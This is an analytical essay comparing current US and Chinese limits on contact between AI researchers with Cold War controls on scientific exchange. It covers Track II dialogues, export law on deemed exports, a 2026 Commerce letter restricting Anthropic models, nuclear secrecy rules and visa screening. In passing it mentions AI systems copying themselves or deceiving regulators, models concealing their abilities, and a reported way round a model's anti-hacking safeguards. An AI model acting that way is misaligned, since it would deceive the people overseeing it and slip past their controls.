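# Security restrictions on contact between American and Chinese AI researchers, compared with Cold War controls on scientific exchange

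## What a scientists' channel does and what the controls act on

The United States and China both restrict contact between their artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, limiting what they may tell each other, where they may travel, which institutions they may work with and whose money they may take. The United States and the Soviet Union set comparable limits on scientists during the Cold War, yet American and Soviet scientists met for decades to discuss how to make nuclear weapons less dangerous. That history bears on whether AI researchers who are allowed to share very little can still pass a useful technical proposal from one rival state to the other.

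A sceptic would say that a scientists' channel cannot be useful under these rules. The people who understand the most advanced systems are the ones the rules restrict most, so a meeting that complies will tend to consist of people with little to contribute. But a safety measure need not contain a secret, and a government may be able to adopt one without learning anything about how its rival builds its systems. Which view is right depends on the proposal and on what must happen to it between the first conversation and a government's decision.

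### Channels, tracks and technical proposals

A channel is a recurring meeting or working link through which experts from two rival states exchange ideas that may reach their governments. Experts can raise an idea at a single conference, but only repeated contact lets them consult people at home and return with objections.

Diplomats classify channels by who takes part. Track I consists of talks between governments, and Track II of talks between non-officials, such as academics, company researchers and retired generals. Track 1.5 adds serving officials who attend in a private capacity. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "Track Two" in 1981, more than twenty years after nuclear scientists had begun holding such talks. Neither Track 1.5 nor Track II carries the official weight of government talks, as the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) points out, but both give participants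 privacy and room to build trust. NTI's *Risky Business* gives the example of a Chinese-American Track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear strategy, which ran from 2004 to 2019 and included think-tank experts, retired officials, and active government and military officers. The lack of official weight helps at the start because participants can think aloud without committing anyone, but it becomes a handicap later, when someone with authority has to act.

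A technical proposal is a specific, checkable suggestion about equipment, tests, data or procedures that both governments could adopt. "Fit each warhead with a coded lock" is a technical proposal, unlike the sentiment that nuclear weapons should be secure, because an engineer can tell whether the lock works and a government can say whether it has fitted one.

To get anywhere, such a proposal needs four things from a channel:

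1. Someone must state it, in enough detail for the other side to criticise.
2. People who know the technology must revise it, because a first version rarely suits both countries' equipment.
3. The two sides must test it jointly, if neither would otherwise believe that it works.
4. Someone must deliver it to officials who can act on it.

One real case is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, write that the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, and that it could do so because early PALs were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive weapons information. Soviet engineers could revise the designs for their own warheads without showing those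 warheads to Americans. The idea didn't depend on a joint test either, because a lock on a Soviet weapon protects both countries whether or not Americans have inspected it. The remaining step was delivery, since someone in charge of Soviet weapons had to hear of the device and take it seriously.

Two governments that agreed to limit the computing power used to train AI models might want a method for verifying how much a developer had used. Bucknall and colleagues judge that research of this kind is unlikely to make AI systems more capable, so sharing the idea looks safe enough. Developing and using the method is riskier. Building it into hardware could require deep knowledge of each side's chips, and inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security systems. A rival that helped to design the mechanism might also hide a backdoor in it and later feign compliance. As partial remedies,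 Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the mechanism in the open, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, or choosing designs that do not depend on the particular chip. But while a state that trusts nobody can still use a PAL, a verification method is useful only if the rival believes its results, which makes joint testing hard to avoid.

### Two kinds of Cold War contact

American and Soviet scientists met under two quite different arrangements, which people often group together as "Cold War scientific exchange." Only one of them dealt mainly with arms control.

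The official exchange programme was the larger of the two. It grew out of the four-power Geneva meetings of 1955, where, according to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), the Soviet side turned down Western plans for multilateral contacts and proposed bilateral ones. William Lacy, a State Department special assistant, and Georgy Zarubin, the Soviet ambassador, opened formal talks in Washington in October 1957 and signed the Lacy-Zarubin agreement on 27 January 1958. The agreement covered ballet companies and exhibitions as well as scholars. According to the Russian International Affairs Council, it fixed the length of scholarly visits, the number of delegates and the cities they would see.

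The American and Soviet governments wanted different things from the exchange programme. In public, Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President on the Agreement With the Soviet Union*, hoped for "a better understanding" between the two peoples. Privately, according to a note to the *Memorandum From Secretary of State Dulles to President Eisenhower*, he raised the idea of a larger student exchange "in the interest of accelerating the awakening of Russia." The Soviet government cared most about technology. American officials knew this and, according to the National Research Council, often withheld approval of technical visits to win Soviet consent to cultural ones. The exchanges were also used for intelligence, and the CIA's *Informal History* of the programme describes a standing committee responsible for getting as much information as possible from them while keeping American losses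 of technology small.

The governments renewed the agreement for two years at a time at first, and later for three or more, and versions of it lasted until the Soviet Union collapsed. The first renewal, which the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* dates to 21 November 1959, took under three weeks to negotiate and widened scientific and industrial visits. According to *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*, by Robert Byrnes, a historian who took part in the exchanges, the 1964 talks took seven weeks and cut the academic programmes substantially, the 1966 and 1968 agreements cut them further, and the 1970 agreement reversed the decline after one week of talks. Byrnes finds that the number of travellers lagged about two years behind politics, and concludes that the exchanges reflected changes in the relationship more than they caused them. Exchanges of scientists were also the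 least popular part of the scheme among Americans. In a Harris poll of December 1963, 69 per cent approved of exchanging young scholars, but only 34 per cent favoured exchanges of scientists and engineers.

The scientific core of the programme was a separate agreement between the two academies of sciences, signed by their presidents on 9 July 1959 and reprinted by the National Research Council. Each academy would send about twenty prominent scientists over two years to lecture and see research in progress. It would also send others for month-long visits or research stays of up to a year, with three months' notice of each visitor's scientific interests and the institutions they hoped to see. The sending academy paid for international travel, and the host paid for lodging and medical care.

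Appendices list forty subjects for these visits, none of them about disarmament. The Soviet side asked for spectroscopy, automatic control, antibiotics and information theory, among others, and the Americans asked for radio astronomy, probability, cosmic rays and weather prediction. Some of the Soviet requests, such as aeroelasticity and gas dynamics, had obvious military uses.

The academies kept renewing this agreement too, at first as an annex to the general one (*Soviet‐American exchanges*, Physics Today, 1964). By the mid-1970s, exchanges had reached 167 person-months a year in each direction. A panel under the economist Carl Kaysen reviewed the programme in 1977, and its list of the programme's aims ranged from training young scientists to promoting trade. Disarmament appears once in that list, as one of five global problems that also include food and energy.

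Scientists discussed nuclear weapons mostly elsewhere. The Pugwash conferences are named after the village in Nova Scotia where 22 participants, four of them Soviet, met in July 1957. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting, which answered a 1955 call by Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others for scientists to confer on the danger of nuclear war. Participants were invited, often on a personal recommendation. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe the working groups and symposia that grew up around the conferences as a way to analyse arms control in more detail and then, ideally, pass the findings discreetly to governments through political contacts. Delivery, the fourth step, was therefore a founding aim. Byrnes places Pugwash entirely outside the exchange agreements. He adds that most of the meetings were brief and hurried,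 but that many members took their views to their political leaders.

Pugwash was multinational and grew quickly, and some Americans wanted something smaller. The result, according to *RG XXI-B*, an archive guide from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, was a committee that had Ford Foundation money from 1963 and that its members usually called the Soviet-American Disarmament Study. The biochemist Paul Doty led it, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice-president of the Soviet academy, secured Soviet cooperation. Its first Soviet-American meeting, in June 1964, was off the record and dealt with international tension, the spread of nuclear weapons and anti-missile systems. Such a small group could matter because of who took part. A participant list at the National Security Archive includes Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant, and identifies Millionshchikov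 as a former deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute, the Soviet nuclear research centre.

Millionshchikov's career also explains why people confuse the two arrangements, since he held high office in the academy that ran the exchanges and chaired the Soviet Pugwash committee. The distinction became even less clear in the 1980s, when the two academies set up their own arms control committees, which first met in full in January 1982. The American academy still treated the activities separately. After Moscow banished the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov to Gorky, the academy suspended joint workshops from 1980 to 1985. It let individual exchange visits continue, and it exempted the arms control talks because it thought they were too important to stop.

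So evidence about one arrangement does not necessarily apply to the other. A refused visa for a Soviet chemist shows that the exchange programme was under strain, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a proposal on missile defence could reach the Kremlin.

### The AI counterparts

AI has counterparts to both Pugwash and the exchange programme. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Track II series between Chinese and Western scientists, most resemble Pugwash. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) report in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* that the series produced a call at Ditchley for coordinated action on AI risks and a later statement in Beijing that set "red lines" against, for example, AI systems that copy themselves autonomously or deceive regulators. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing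 run a smaller Track II dialogue on AI in national security, which has produced a shared glossary of AI terms. Joint academic research is the counterpart of the exchange programme, though no treaty sets its size. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the Americans' main foreign partner in AI safety papers. On Track I, officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and the two governments agreed on a new AI dialogue in 2026.

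The two cases differ in a way that favours AI. The forty subjects of 1959 left out arms control, whereas a jointly written paper on AI safety may contain a technical proposal that its Chinese and American authors have already revised. The AI dialogues, however, are short of technical expertise. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a report from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, cites a count of eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI between 2022 and spring 2024, only two of them specifically about the safety and governance of the most advanced systems. Most participants came from foreign policy or the military, and few were engineers. Pugwash began with physicists who understood the bomb and then had to gain access to officials. Many AI dialogues start closer to officials but lack people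 who could revise a technical proposal.

### Four points of control

Governments can interfere with any of these channels at four points.

Security controls can restrict the information scientists share. In 1959 the Commerce Department asked for a seat on the intelligence committee that watched over the exchanges, because it administered export controls on technical data. The same department now administers the export rules that American AI researchers must consult. These limits make it harder for scientists to state a proposal, and harder still to revise it, because criticism tends to draw out details that a prepared talk can omit.

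Governments can restrict researchers' travel through visas on one side and permission to leave on the other. Ideas can still cross a border in print when the people who had them can't. But revising those ideas usually takes repeated conversation, and a joint test may need engineers in the same room.

Governments can control institutions and money. Cuts at the National Science Foundation, which paid for the American half of the academy exchange, helped reduce the exchange from 167 person-months a year to 50 by the early 1980s, although no one was banned from taking part. Doty's study group stopped operating within the American Academy when its Ford grant ran out. AI researchers face pressure from budgets and also from lists of foreign institutions to avoid. Joint testing is the most vulnerable to this pressure because it needs equipment, staff and a legal agreement between employers.

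Finally, the controls can determine who has authority to speak. When Harvard tried to deal directly with Leningrad State University around 1960, it discovered by accident that its president's letters to the rector went first to a Soviet ministry, which did not always pass them on. The rector had no power to agree to anything. A scientist in that position can state an idea and improve it, but delivering it depends on whether the state has approved the conversation. A scientist without approval may prefer to say nothing.

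## What researchers may say: US export controls and Cold War secrecy rules

Most American AI research is unclassified, so the main legal limit on what an American may tell a Chinese colleague comes from export control law, which people usually associate with goods. Nuclear physicists in the Cold War worked mainly under secrecy law, although by 1980 the government had begun to apply export rules to scientists too. The two kinds of law differ in what they forbid people to say and in who must decide whether something is forbidden.

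### How export law reaches a conversation

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the Commerce Department power over "dual-use" exports, those with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses that power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations include the Commerce Control List, on which every entry has a classification number. As Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls*, the EAR's rules on end users and end uses also apply to American items that aren't on the list.

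The regulations apply to information as well as objects. They define "technology" roughly as whatever someone needs to know to develop, produce or use an item. The case for controlling information goes back at least to 1976, when a Defense Science Board task force under J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments argued that a rival gains more from learning how to design and make a machine than from buying one.

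US export rules cover the "release" of technology, which can be an oral or written exchange, or letting a foreign person inspect something that reveals the technology, according to Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is known as a deemed export. The next paragraph of the rule, as reproduced on the trade reference site CustomsMobile, treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. American permanent residents are exempt, as BIS's *Deemed Exports* notes. A conversation in Boston with a Chinese citizen on a student visa may therefore count as an export to China, but the same conversation with a Chinese citizen who holds a green card does not.

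None of this means that every technical conversation with a Chinese citizen needs a licence. An American who wants to know whether she may explain something has to work through a series of questions:

1. Is the information subject to the EAR at all? Published information and fundamental research are not.
2. If it is, does the control list restrict it for the colleague's country?
3. If the list does not restrict it, is the colleague or his employer a restricted party, or is a military or intelligence service likely to use the information?
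4. Has BIS told her own employer, by letter, that it needs a licence anyway?

For most academic conversations about AI safety, the answer to the first question ends the matter.

### The exclusions for open research

Information counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it, for example from a library, a website or an open conference. Under the *Code of Federal Regulations* (2018), the exclusion for published information also applies when researchers send material they intend to publish to journal reviewers, organisers of open conferences, other researchers doing fundamental research, or co-authors, whether domestic or foreign. An American and a co-author in Beijing can therefore exchange drafts for months if they intend to publish the paper.

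The fundamental research exclusion covers work at an earlier stage, when there may be no manuscript. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines such research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field normally publish and pass around freely, provided that the researchers have not agreed to hold anything back for commercial or national security reasons. A sponsor may check a paper to protect a patent or information it supplied, but if it can block the results for other reasons, the exclusion lapses until the restriction ends. Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* adds that a project also loses the exclusion if it accepts citizenship-based limits on who may join. A laboratory that agrees to a sponsor's ban on Chinese team members therefore loses the exclusion that would have let it discuss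 the work freely with Chinese researchers.

The exclusion covers the results of research but not necessarily the information used to produce them. If a chip manufacturer gives a university laboratory confidential specifications to study ways of verifying how a chip has been used, those specifications remain subject to the EAR even though the resulting paper is not.

Once a company decides to keep a result proprietary, the result becomes subject to the EAR. If a university team that means to publish and a company team that doesn't both invent the same test for whether a model conceals its abilities, only the company's version falls under the regulations. The company can usually change this by publishing. This creates an odd incentive, since it may be safer to tell the whole world something than to tell one Chinese engineer in private. The rule makes some sense, because nobody can keep a public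 document from a particular country and American courts are very reluctant to let the government stop publication. But publication can't be undone. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone needs to run it.

### What the rules cover in AI

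Model weights briefly had their own entry on the control list. In January 2025, under the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the weights of certain advanced "closed" models, meaning models whose weights had not been published, with a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the framework, and BIS formally deleted the entry for weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unpublished American weights can still fall under the end-use and end-user rules, but the control list no longer has an entry specifically for weights.

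Most of the controls that matter for AI concern chips. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes a BIS rule, dating from November 2023 and restated in May 2026, that requires a licence to export advanced chips to a company headquartered in China even if its data centre is elsewhere. Chinese companies could still rent chips owned by others. BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, so data centres in third countries could serve customers who could not have received the chips themselves.

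The rule of 19 November 2026 narrows that opening. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 chip rates at about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. Linked data centres count together, and data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipment. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule narrows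 the old position but does not entirely overturn it.

This rule limits computing power more than speech. Two researchers who rent a few dozen chips for a joint experiment would be far below the threshold, but the rule could still affect them because a data centre operator that already serves large Chinese customers has a reason to turn away small ones as well. A safety experiment on a frontier model might also need far more than a few dozen chips.

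### The Anthropic letter of June 2026

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that, before anyone used such a letter on an AI model, the Commerce Department had sent them fairly regularly to American sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China, and that it does not publish them.

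On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model with safeguards against use in hacking. It had held back its more powerful Mythos models because they were so good at finding flaws in software. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its release. Then cybersecurity researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, reported a way round the safeguards. Anthropic said the method found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

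On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, requiring the company to get a licence before exporting its Mythos or Fable models to any country or giving any foreigner access to them. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), expressly included deemed exports, which here meant giving access to foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. The licence requirement also applied to the company's own foreign employees in the United States.

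Early accounts disagreed about the legal basis. Just Security, writing before the letter became public, guessed that the department had relied on its powers over weapons of mass destruction. Reuters then saw a copy. Its report, carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), describes a concern that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models, and a claim of authority under ECRA over emerging technologies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick invoked. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a person that they need a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military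 intelligence in certain countries. Whether these provisions authorised everything in the letter is a separate question.

There are good reasons to doubt that they did. Section 744.22 concerns named countries, but Lutnick's order applied to Canadians as much as to Russians, and Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented. The emerging-technology power comes with a process of interagency review and public notice. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the department had followed that process and, if not, why it thought it could skip the process.

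The most basic question was whether an export had happened at all. Users of a hosted model type questions and read answers, but never receive its weights or code. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that industry had relied on for the view that remote use of software is not an export. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* observes that, under the theory behind the letter, an export could occur even with the model and its user both in the United States, much as if someone had explained controlled know-how to the user. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

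The department began easing the directive on 26 June with a second letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The letter lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. On 30 June the department ended the directive altogether after eighteen days, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 became widely available again, but according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations that the government had approved. This is why some accounts describe a full withdrawal and others a partial one.

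BIS has not given up the method. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In early August the administration reportedly finalised a voluntary framework for releasing frontier models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). A researcher planning a joint project with Chinese colleagues therefore cannot look up its terms.

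### One colleague, three disclosures

Suppose an American engineer at an AI company meets a researcher from a Beijing university at a workshop in California. The researcher is a Chinese citizen without American permanent residence, and his university is not on any restricted-party list.

She begins by explaining a paper her team has published. The information is outside the EAR, so it doesn't matter that he is Chinese or who employs him. She can go through the proofs and correct his misunderstandings. The risk is that she will drift into unpublished information. For example, he may ask why the team chose one design over another, and the answer may depend on an experiment the company has kept private.

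Next he asks how the company tests whether a model can help someone break into computer systems. The company has not published the method and does not intend to, so the method is subject to the EAR, and describing it to him would be a deemed export to China. She may still not need a licence, because a general procedure for scoring a model's answers does not obviously match anything on the control list. But the list does include technology for developing intrusion software and for producing some dangerous pathogens, so a test that included working attack code or laboratory instructions could require a licence. She would also have to consider whether a Chinese military or intelligence service was likely to end up using the method. Her employment contract may forbid the disclosure even if the export rules allow it. If the company decided to publish the method, she could send him the draft and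 ask for comments.

Finally, she offers him an account on a model that her company has not released. Under BIS's older opinions, this would not be an export as long as he used the model remotely and received no code or controlled technology. While Lutnick's letter was in force, the offer would have required a licence if the model had been Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The letter never applied to other companies' models, and BIS has since withdrawn it, so no general rule now forbids her to give him access. But BIS could send her company a letter of its own at any time. If she instead gave him the weights to take home, she would be transferring the model itself, and the older opinions on remote access would not cover that.

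### What Cold War physicists could not say

The secrecy rules for American nuclear scientists were stricter but clearer. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept in modified form. The category covered all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of fissile material, and on its use to produce energy, except what the Atomic Energy Commission had declassified. Lawyers call such information "born secret", because it was secret from the moment someone thought of it, without any official having to classify it. Anyone who disclosed it with reason to believe it would help a foreign nation could go to prison for ten years.

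The category could restrict people who had never worked for the government. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge still blocked publication for about six months, until similar material appeared elsewhere and the government dropped the case.

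For most scientists, though, the restrictions came with a security clearance. To see Restricted Data they needed a background investigation and a job that required the information, and they could discuss it only with others who had both. Officials also expected people with inside knowledge to keep quiet about some things that were already public, because a cleared physicist who commented on a newspaper's description of a weapon might confirm that it was right.

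In 1950 Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote an article for *Scientific American* opposing the hydrogen bomb. He believed that everything technical in it was public knowledge, but the Atomic Energy Commission demanded cuts after printing had begun, and its agents supervised the burning of 3,000 copies. The commission was concerned partly because readers abroad would give a technical remark more weight if it came from Bethe. This is a problem for any channel between rivals, because the people whose comments would be most useful also reveal the most by commenting.

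The government also scrutinized the acquaintances of scientists who held clearances. The commission withdrew Robert Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954 partly because of his past associations with communists. Reporting rules later became more systematic. In November 1985 President Reagan directed government departments to have employees report contacts with foreigners that might have an intelligence purpose. Under rules in force since 2017, anyone with a clearance must report close, continuing ties with foreign nationals and seek approval for private foreign travel. Such rules make it more troublesome for a scientist to attend a meeting with Russians or Chinese, though they do not forbid it, and someone who expects to need a clearance later may stay at home.

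The government could also change what was secret, and sometimes did so on a large scale. Before the United Nations conference on peaceful atomic energy in Geneva in August 1955, the Atomic Energy Commission declassified a great deal of information about reactors. Soviet and Western physicists could then compare measurements they had made in secret, and found that many of them agreed. Officials later had to make a similar decision before telling the Soviet Union about PALs. A cleared scientist could not make such a decision himself, but once officials had made it, he knew what he could say.

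### Export rules at scientific meetings, 1980-85

Détente ended with the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and American officials grew more worried that the Soviet military was relying on Western technology. They could not retroactively classify all the research that concerned them, because much of it was civilian, so they turned to export law.

In February 1980, shortly before the American Vacuum Society held a small international meeting in Santa Barbara on magnetic bubble memory, a way of storing computer data, the Commerce Department warned the organisers that presenting the work to Soviet-bloc scientists could amount to an unlicensed export. The society withdrew those scientists' invitations. Chinese scientists, whose government was then on better terms with Washington, could attend if they promised in writing not to pass the information to listed countries. The department's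 theory, which also underlies the modern deemed export, was that information left the country when a foreigner heard it.

Other interventions targeted papers. In August 1982, days before a meeting of the optical engineering society SPIE in San Diego, the Defense Department objected to unclassified papers on work it had largely funded, and authors withdrew more than a hundred of the meeting's roughly six hundred papers. At another SPIE meeting, near Washington in April 1985, the organisers put some papers into restricted sessions that excluded most foreigners. That September, the presidents of a dozen scientific and engineering societies told Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger that they would not sponsor such sessions. The recent sanctions dispute at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, resembles these cases in some ways, though it concerned lists of institutions more than the content of papers.

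Late notice made these interventions more damaging. A scientist who knows from the start that a subject is secret can work on something else or prepare a talk that avoids it. The scientists at Santa Barbara and San Diego had prepared unclassified work for open meetings and did not learn until late that officials disagreed about its status. After that, an organiser unsure whether the rules covered a meeting had a reason to leave Soviet scientists off the invitation list without asking anyone.

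### Where the leaks came from

University leaders had been protesting the use of export rules on teaching and research since February 1981, when the presidents of Stanford, Caltech, MIT, Cornell and the University of California sent the government a joint letter. Intelligence officials wanted more restrictions. In January 1982 Admiral Bobby Inman, the CIA's deputy director, told scientists that the public would turn on them if they did not help stop the loss of technology, and suggested that they let the government review some papers before publication.

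The National Academy of Sciences set up a panel to examine the dispute, led by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell. Intelligence agencies gave its members classified briefings. In its September 1982 report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, the panel accepted that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, much of it useful to the Soviet armed forces. But it found that most of this technology had come through espionage, equipment purchases, illegal sales and transfers through third countries. Very little had come through open scientific communication, and even less through universities.

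The Corson panel concluded from this that the government should leave most university research alone and classify the small part that was truly dangerous. It would have accepted milder limits for a narrow grey area in between, such as a chance for the sponsor to comment before publication. Research would fall into the grey area only if it met four conditions. The field had to be moving quickly from science to application. It had to have direct military uses, or be dual-use and involve production techniques. It had to offer the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term. And the United States had to be the only source of the information, or the other sources had to guard it equally well.

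Outsiders could not check the classified briefings behind the panel's finding, and the CIA published a less reassuring account in September 1985. Using evidence of how Soviet agencies set their collection targets, the CIA listed American universities and scientific conferences among the places where those agencies looked. Both accounts could be true, because a spy agency can send people to many conferences and still get most of what it values elsewhere. But the CIA's evidence makes it hard to argue that open meetings gave the Soviet military nothing.

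The Corson report's conditions work quite well as a filter for AI research. AI moves from research to use much faster than most of the fields that worried officials in 1982, and it has plain military uses. Yet many safety methods would fail the last condition, because Chinese researchers work on the same problems and publish their own results. An unpublished technique for making models more capable might meet all four conditions. The report's evidence on leakage is harder to apply to AI, because it was strongest for universities, whereas much of the knowledge a rival would want about today's most advanced models is held by companies that do not intend to publish it.

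On 21 September 1985 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which adopted much of the panel's approach. The directive made it national policy that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required controlling federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government was to do so through classification. The EAR's exclusion for fundamental research still uses the directive's definition, with changes.

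NSDD-189 has two gaps that matter for AI. It allows restrictions under "applicable" statutes, which include export control law. It also distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research and industrial development, so it gives little protection to a company that doesn't publish its best work. The directive was a 1985 compromise that suited universities publishing government-funded research, and they still benefit from it when they study AI. It was never meant for a private laboratory that has a commercial secret to protect and a safety method that Chinese engineers ought to hear about.

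### Marked secrets and judged ones

Cold War scientists with clearances could usually ask someone what they were allowed to discuss. Laboratories had classification officers and written guides, and documents carried markings, so a physicist going to a Pugwash meeting could find out in advance which subjects to avoid. Restricted Data was secret from the moment it was created, even if nobody had marked it, but the Atomic Energy Act defined it by subject, and people in the field knew roughly what it covered. An AI researcher at a company has to judge whether a remark reveals something unpublished, whether the control list covers it, and who the listener is and works for. The company's export lawyers can advise before a meeting, but they are little help with questions that come up during it.

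The rules also change differently. During the Cold War, a classification guide could change, and Bethe's experience in 1950 shows that officials could act with little warning or justification. But the June letter, without a published rule, made it illegal overnight to give any foreigner unlicensed access to two models, one of which had been on public sale. A joint project that depends on access to a company's model can therefore be legal when the participants plan it and illegal by the time they meet. Wilful violations of export law carry up to twenty years in prison, so the company's lawyers are likely to advise against anything of doubtful legality.

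Export law is more permissive than the Cold War secrecy rules in one respect. If a nuclear scientist's idea for making weapons safer fell within Restricted Data, the scientist had to wait for the government to release it. An AI company can usually release its own safety method by publishing it, without asking permission. The main obstacle is the company's reluctance to give away something it paid to develop, which is easier to overcome than a criminal statute.

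### Which steps the rules block

Export rules do little to stop an American from making a technical proposal if she makes it publicly. Cold War secrecy rules could block a proposal entirely if it contained Restricted Data, but a general proposal, such as putting a lock on every warhead, often did not need to include any.

Revision is harder. Co-authors can exchange drafts of work they mean to publish, and university researchers can argue about it freely. But the best objection may come from a company engineer who knows that the method fails on a system her employer has not described in public. She can say that she has doubts, but her reasons may be proprietary and subject to the EAR. A weapons designer at a Cold War meeting had the same difficulty, but he could more easily tell which reasons were secret.

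Export controls hinder joint tests most. The partners may need access to an unreleased model, a copy of its weights or a large amount of computing power, and in 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules on all three. Universities can avoid some of these restrictions by testing published models on modest hardware. That would be enough to check many evaluation methods, but it would not show whether a method works on the unreleased systems that most worry the two governments.

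The information rules barely restrict the delivery of a proposal. An American can hand a published one to a Chinese official as lawfully as to anyone else. This changes if the proposal includes unpublished technology and the official works for the armed forces or an intelligence service, because the end-use rules are meant to exclude these recipients. These officials are also the people who would have to adopt a proposal about AI in military systems.

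## Who may enter the United States: visas and visitor screening

An American and a Chinese researcher may be unable to meet in the United States even if the law allows them to discuss a safety test. An American laboratory can invite a Chinese colleague, but a consular officer decides whether to issue a visa, and a border officer can still refuse entry to someone who has one.

### From the invitation to the airport

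A Chinese researcher coming for a workshop or a few days of talks usually applies for a B-1 business visa. A student applies for an F visa, and a scholar coming for a research stay usually applies for a J exchange visitor visa. The strictest rule aimed at Chinese scientists covers F and J visas but not the B-1, so the same person may be able to attend a three-day meeting but not stay for a six-month project.

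The consular officer considers whether the applicant might take home controlled technology. Immigration law bars anyone who the officer has reason to believe is coming to break export law, even if that is not the main purpose of the trip. If the applicant works in a sensitive field, the officer can send the case to Washington for an interagency security check called Visas Mantis. The State Department's list of sensitive fields included artificial intelligence as early as 2002, under robotics.

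The check can take so long that the visitor misses the event. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that a sample of Mantis cases from 2003 took 67 days on average, and that the average had fallen to about 15 days by late 2004. Some later applicants waited more than a year. NPR's *Visas Are The Newest Weapon In U.S.-China Rivalry*, from 2019, describes one graduate student who waited four months and an aerospace engineer who was still waiting after more than five months. Even a successful applicant may receive a short-term visa and have to repeat the check before the next meeting. The checks have also caught scientists who were hiding ties to the Chinese military.

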